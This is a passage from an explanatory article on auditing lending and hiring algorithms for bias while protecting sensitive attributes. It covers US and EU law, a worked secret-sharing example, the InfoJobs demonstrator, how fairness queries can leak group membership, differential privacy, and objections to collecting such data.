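That reading is in dispute. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal court on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit against the rule. States can also set their own rules, as New Jersey did when it adopted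 a disparate-impact rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the industry's complaint that the state's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and gender are not special categories, so they are easier to use.

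One exception is explicit consent, but people must give it freely. European data protection authorities doubt that people can consent freely when the organisation asking has power over them. A job candidate may fear that refusing will count against them, so He et al. conclude that employers generally can't rely on consent to collect such data for fairness checks.

The EU's AI Act offers another route. Its Article 10(5) originally let providers, the organisations that develop an AI system, use special-category data to find and correct bias in "high-risk" systems. These include software for sorting CVs and scoring credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which keeps this permission and extends it to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk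 systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems.

Anyone relying on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
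- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The permission applies from 2 August 2026, but the same regulation postponed the main obligations for systems such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, including the duty the permission supports, to 2 December 2027. The permission also extends to deployers and ordinary systems, but that extension comes with no obligation to look for bias.

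It is less clear whether Article 4a covers checks on a system already in use. He and colleagues, writing before the final text, argued that the old exception and the draft amendment both covered only data used to train, validate and test a model. The final wording for providers of high-risk systems still refers to the rules on those datasets. The wording for deployers doesn't mention datasets, and it singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, so a company could argue that it covers live decisions. But the preamble states that the old limits carry over. The National Law Review reported that data protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January to keep the scope clearly limited.

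The GDPR itself may change under a separate "data omnibus", which is still a proposal. EU governments agreed their position on it on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes it as weakening data protection and opening up personal data for AI training.

### Splitting an answer in two

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from data that none of them sees in full. A simple form splits each person's answer into two numbers, called shares, neither of which reveals anything about the answer on its own.

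Suppose six people apply for a loan, and each tells an independent organisation which group they belong to. The organisation codes group a as 1 and group b as 0. For each applicant, it draws a random number from 0 to 99 and keeps it as its own share. It then calculates the lender's share, which is the number from 0 to 99 that makes the two shares add up to the applicant's code, ignoring any hundreds. It sends the lender's share to the lender and deletes the applicant's answer.

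| Applicant | True group (hidden) | Organisation's share | Lender's share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 37 | 64 | Approved |
| 2 | a | 82 | 19 | Approved |
| 3 | a | 5 | 96 | Refused |
| 4 | b | 61 | 39 | Approved |
| 5 | b | 14 | 86 | Refused |
| 6 | b | 90 | 10 | Refused |

The lender's share for the first applicant is 64. The organisation's share would be 37 if the applicant belonged to a and 36 if they belonged to b. Both numbers were equally likely, so the lender learns nothing about the applicant's group from its own share. The organisation's share is a random number, so it doesn't reveal the group either.

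To count the members of a, each party adds up its own column and drops the hundreds. The organisation gets 89 and the lender gets 14. These add up to 103, and dropping the hundred leaves 3, so a has three members. The lender then lists the reference numbers of the three applicants it approved, and both parties repeat the sum for those applicants. They get 80 and 22, which add up to 102, so two of the approved applicants belong to a and the third belongs to b. The approval rates are 2 in 3 for a and 1 in 3 for b, a gap of 33 percentage points. Apart from the reference numbers, the parties have exchanged only totals.

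(With more applicants they would need a range larger than 0 to 99. More elaborate protocols can also hide the decisions from the organisation.)

The method keeps the attribute private only if the two parties don't pool their shares, because adding a person's two shares reveals their group. He et al. assume that both parties follow the protocol and don't collude, which they consider realistic for organisations with different incentives, such as a company and an outside auditor.

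### A trial on a jobs platform

He and colleagues designed such a system for InfoJobs, a platform with over 10 million candidates and 60,000 active companies. A trusted third party, perhaps a research centre or a non-profit, would run a separate web page where candidates could state their ethnicity or other attributes. The third party would create shares for everybody, using a dummy code for people who declined, so that the company couldn't tell who had answered.

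The third party is there for legal as well as technical reasons. Candidates would give their consent to an organisation with no say in who gets the job, which reduces the pressure to agree. He and colleagues think this makes valid consent more likely, but they leave open who could serve as the third party and who would supervise it. The timing is also unresolved, because their legal analysis relies on asking candidates after they have their results, while their protocol sends candidates to the third party once they have applied. Article 4a would be an awkward alternative to consent because it bans access by other parties.

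InfoJobs ran an in-house demonstrator, which took about 46 minutes to process 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates for 8,429 jobs, covering January to June 2024. It used only age and gender, which candidates had volunteered during normal use of the platform. InfoJobs simulated the third party itself by storing the two sets of shares separately.

The demonstrator therefore shows that the calculations are fast enough for regular monitoring of a large platform. In a separate test on simulated pools of 10 to 10,000 candidates, the results differed from an ordinary calculation by about one in a billion on average. But the company already held the data, so nothing was kept from it, and nobody asked candidates to trust an outside body with their ethnicity. He and colleagues don't report whether there were gaps between groups, so the trial doesn't show whether hiring on the platform was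 fair.

Building it took a data scientist about five months, with help from colleagues. Most of the work went into combining data sources, calculating results in advance and designing the dashboard. The bigger difficulty was getting product teams, sales staff and clients to read the figures correctly. It was also hard to decide how large a gap should trigger an alert, because European law has no numerical threshold like the American 0.8 ratio, and a court may accept a disadvantage that has an objective justification. Equal opportunity was hard to measure because a platform can't judge by hand who was qualified for thousands of jobs. If it uses its own matching scores instead, any bias in those scores enters the definition of "qualified".

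He and colleagues cite the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which uses the same mathematics to compare pay by gender and race without seeing each participant's confidential data. This is a somewhat different problem, because the Council needs to hide the participants' data rather than an attribute the decision-maker lacks.

### What repeated questions reveal

Multi-party computation hides the inputs to a calculation but publishes the result, and exact results can reveal individuals' attributes. Some lenders that don't use cryptography have the same problem. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2023) describes institutions in which a compliance team holds A. Developers, who aren't allowed to see A, send the team their models and get back the fairness gap.

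A developer can learn one person's group with a single query by submitting a model that approves only that person. Only that person's group then has an approval rate above zero, so the gap (a's rate minus b's) is positive if the person belongs to a and negative if they belong to b.

The compliance team would probably notice a model that approves only one applicant, but a developer can instead submit two ordinary models that differ in a single decision. For the lender with 500 applicants in each group, changing one refusal to an approval raises the gap by 0.2 points if the applicant belongs to a and lowers it by 0.2 points if they belong to b. Repeating this for each applicant reveals everyone's group, and each model is about as accurate as the original.

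With 1,000 applicants, this takes about 1,000 questions. Hamman and colleagues show that far fewer are enough if one group is small. They add a little random variation to all of a model's scores at once, ask for the gap, and repeat. They then use compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a list of mostly zeros from a few combined measurements. In this case, the nonzero entries mark the members of the minority. The number of questions needed grows in proportion to N·log(n/N), where n is the number of people and N is the size of the smaller group, so members of a small minority are the easiest to expose.

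Withholding the sign of the gap doesn't stop the developer from sorting people into two groups, and knowing one person's race is then enough to label everyone. Questions about equal opportunity reveal less, but only because they exclude everyone with Y = 0.

The InfoJobs dashboard could leak in the same way if it ever held secret data, since it supports daily monitoring of individual job offers. Suppose 10 of 20 candidates for a job are women, and one more person applies. The next day's share of women is 52.4% if that person is a woman and 47.6% if not. He and colleagues recommend a minimum number of candidates before showing a result, mainly because small samples are unreliable, but a minimum of 20 would not have protected this candidate.

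### Adding noise

Differential privacy deals with this leak by adding random noise to every answer. In the version Hamman and colleagues use, the developers already know X and Y, and only A needs protection. Take two datasets, S and S′, that are identical except for one person's group. A method M of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for any set T of possible answers,

P(M(S) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) ∈ T)

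With ε = 1, seeing the answers can change the odds that a given person belongs to group *a* by a factor of at most about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

The amount of noise needed depends on how much changing one person's recorded group can change the answer. The simplest method adds enough noise for the worst possible dataset, in which one group has only two members and one person can change the gap by about 50 percentage points. With ε = 1, half of the answers would be off by more than 35 points, so the method would be useless for most audits.

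Hamman and colleagues base the amount of noise on the actual sizes of the groups, with a safeguard so that that amount doesn't reveal too much. This table applies their formula to one question about 1,000 people, with ε = 1.

| Size of the smaller group | Most that one person's group can move the gap | Half of answers are off by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 2.1 points | 12.6 points |
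| 10 | 10.1 points | 79 points |

The answer is still useful for two large groups. For a group of 50, the noise would hide any gap of ordinary size, and for a group of 10 the method does worse than the simple one. An auditor therefore can't measure the treatment of the groups that most need protection from exposure. Asking more questions increases the error. If the developers want the gaps for ten models under the same overall guarantee, the typical error for two groups of 500 rises from 2.4 points to 24.

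In tests on 100 people from the Adult data, the noise prevented Hamman and colleagues' own attack from recovering anyone's group with certainty. But they set ε to 100, and because e^100 has 44 digits, the definition guarantees practically nothing at that level. The tests therefore show only that the noise defeats this one attack, and a better attack might still succeed.

He et al. chose multi-party computation over differential privacy because hiring samples are often small, and the noise that differential privacy adds would obscure the results. That is reasonable for a company's internal monitoring. Multi-party computation keeps the raw answers from the organisations doing the calculation, but unlike differential privacy, it doesn't limit what anyone can infer from the published figures. A system that reports often on small groups needs both methods, or else strict limits on how many queries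 it answers.

### Objections to collecting the data

Even if these methods worked perfectly, some people would object to gathering the data. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that more data is "not always the answer" and that collection can harm the people it is supposed to help.

Some of their concerns are about individuals. Someone who obtains a record of a person's race or sexuality can use it to discriminate, and discrimination is hard to prove in a single case. An organisation may also use the data for purposes people never agreed to. Hamman and colleagues describe a misuse in which a company that knows A can easily fake fairness by showing an advertisement for expensive housing only to rich white people and poor Black people. If the four combinations of race and income are equally common, half of each racial group sees the advertisement, so demographic parity holds even though the Black people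 who could afford the housing never see it.

Collecting data for fairness also raises concerns for whole communities, because it can extend surveillance of groups that are already heavily surveilled. Andrus and Villeneuve also object to treating race or gender as a self-evident variable. They write that being Black in the United States involves generations of oppression as well as a personal characteristic, and that a fixed list of categories misdescribes people whose identity is fluid or has several dimensions. Whoever draws up the list and picks the fairness measure also decides what counts as unfair, usually without consulting the people concerned.

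Companies have less principled reasons for not asking. Many customers would find the question suspicious. The answers could also reveal discrimination, and a company with no plan to fix it would then be liable. Legal departments therefore tend to advise against collecting anything the law doesn't require.

The best reply is that leaving the data out also harms people. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American health authorities often failed to record patients' race, although the national public health agency had asked for it. Andrus and Villeneuve say this obscured how badly the virus was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities. They also describe a familiar cycle in which a company releases a system, individuals expose its discrimination, and the company hastily redesigns it. Less obvious discrimination can go unnoticed.

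Many companies that don't ask for the attribute infer it instead. Inference denies people any say in how they are described and can cause a backlash when it becomes public, as it did when Facebook inferred its users' "ethnic affinity". It also carries some of the greatest risks to accuracy and privacy. Andrus and Villeneuve think asking people directly poses the least risk to privacy and is probably the most accurate approach, though it leaves the most gaps in the data. They don't oppose all collection, and they favor privacy-protecting methods and giving communities a role in governing the data.

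Secret sharing makes it much harder for a company to look up someone's race, and a third party could refuse calculations unrelated to fairness. But the third party still has to offer candidates a list of categories, and someone still has to decide which gaps matter.

### Encryption doesn't bring back the people who decline

Secret sharing also does not correct the bias from selective answers. In the earlier lender example, refused applicants in group b answered half as often as everyone else, so the recorded data showed a gap of 2.9 points when the true gap was 20. A secure calculation on the same answers would also give 2.9.

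A secure system might still help by persuading more people to answer, since candidates who know the employer can't see their reply have less to fear. But rejected candidates may not bother, and He and colleagues leave open the question of how hiring outcomes affect people's willingness to share.

He and colleagues suggest making the usual corrections for missing answers inside the secure calculation. The calculation could weight the people who answered so that they resemble all candidates, or use probabilities of group membership for those who didn't. These corrections still need the same assumptions, and they create new problems. A model that predicts ethnicity well can itself leak sensitive information, and candidates who agreed to a fairness check may not have agreed to help train it. When the decision to answer depends on the attribute itself, He and colleagues recommend reporting bounds,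 though they accept that these may be too wide to act on.

An auditor who suspects selective answers would normally contact some of the people who didn't reply, but this protocol's privacy protections prevent that. The company can't see who declined, and the third party deletes the original answers as soon as it has made the shares. Following up with a sample of those who declined would require the third party to keep a list of them and to tell candidates so before they choose whether to answer. Without such a list, the two parties could still calculate how many approved and how many refused candidates had answered, which would show whether willingness to reply was related to the decision.
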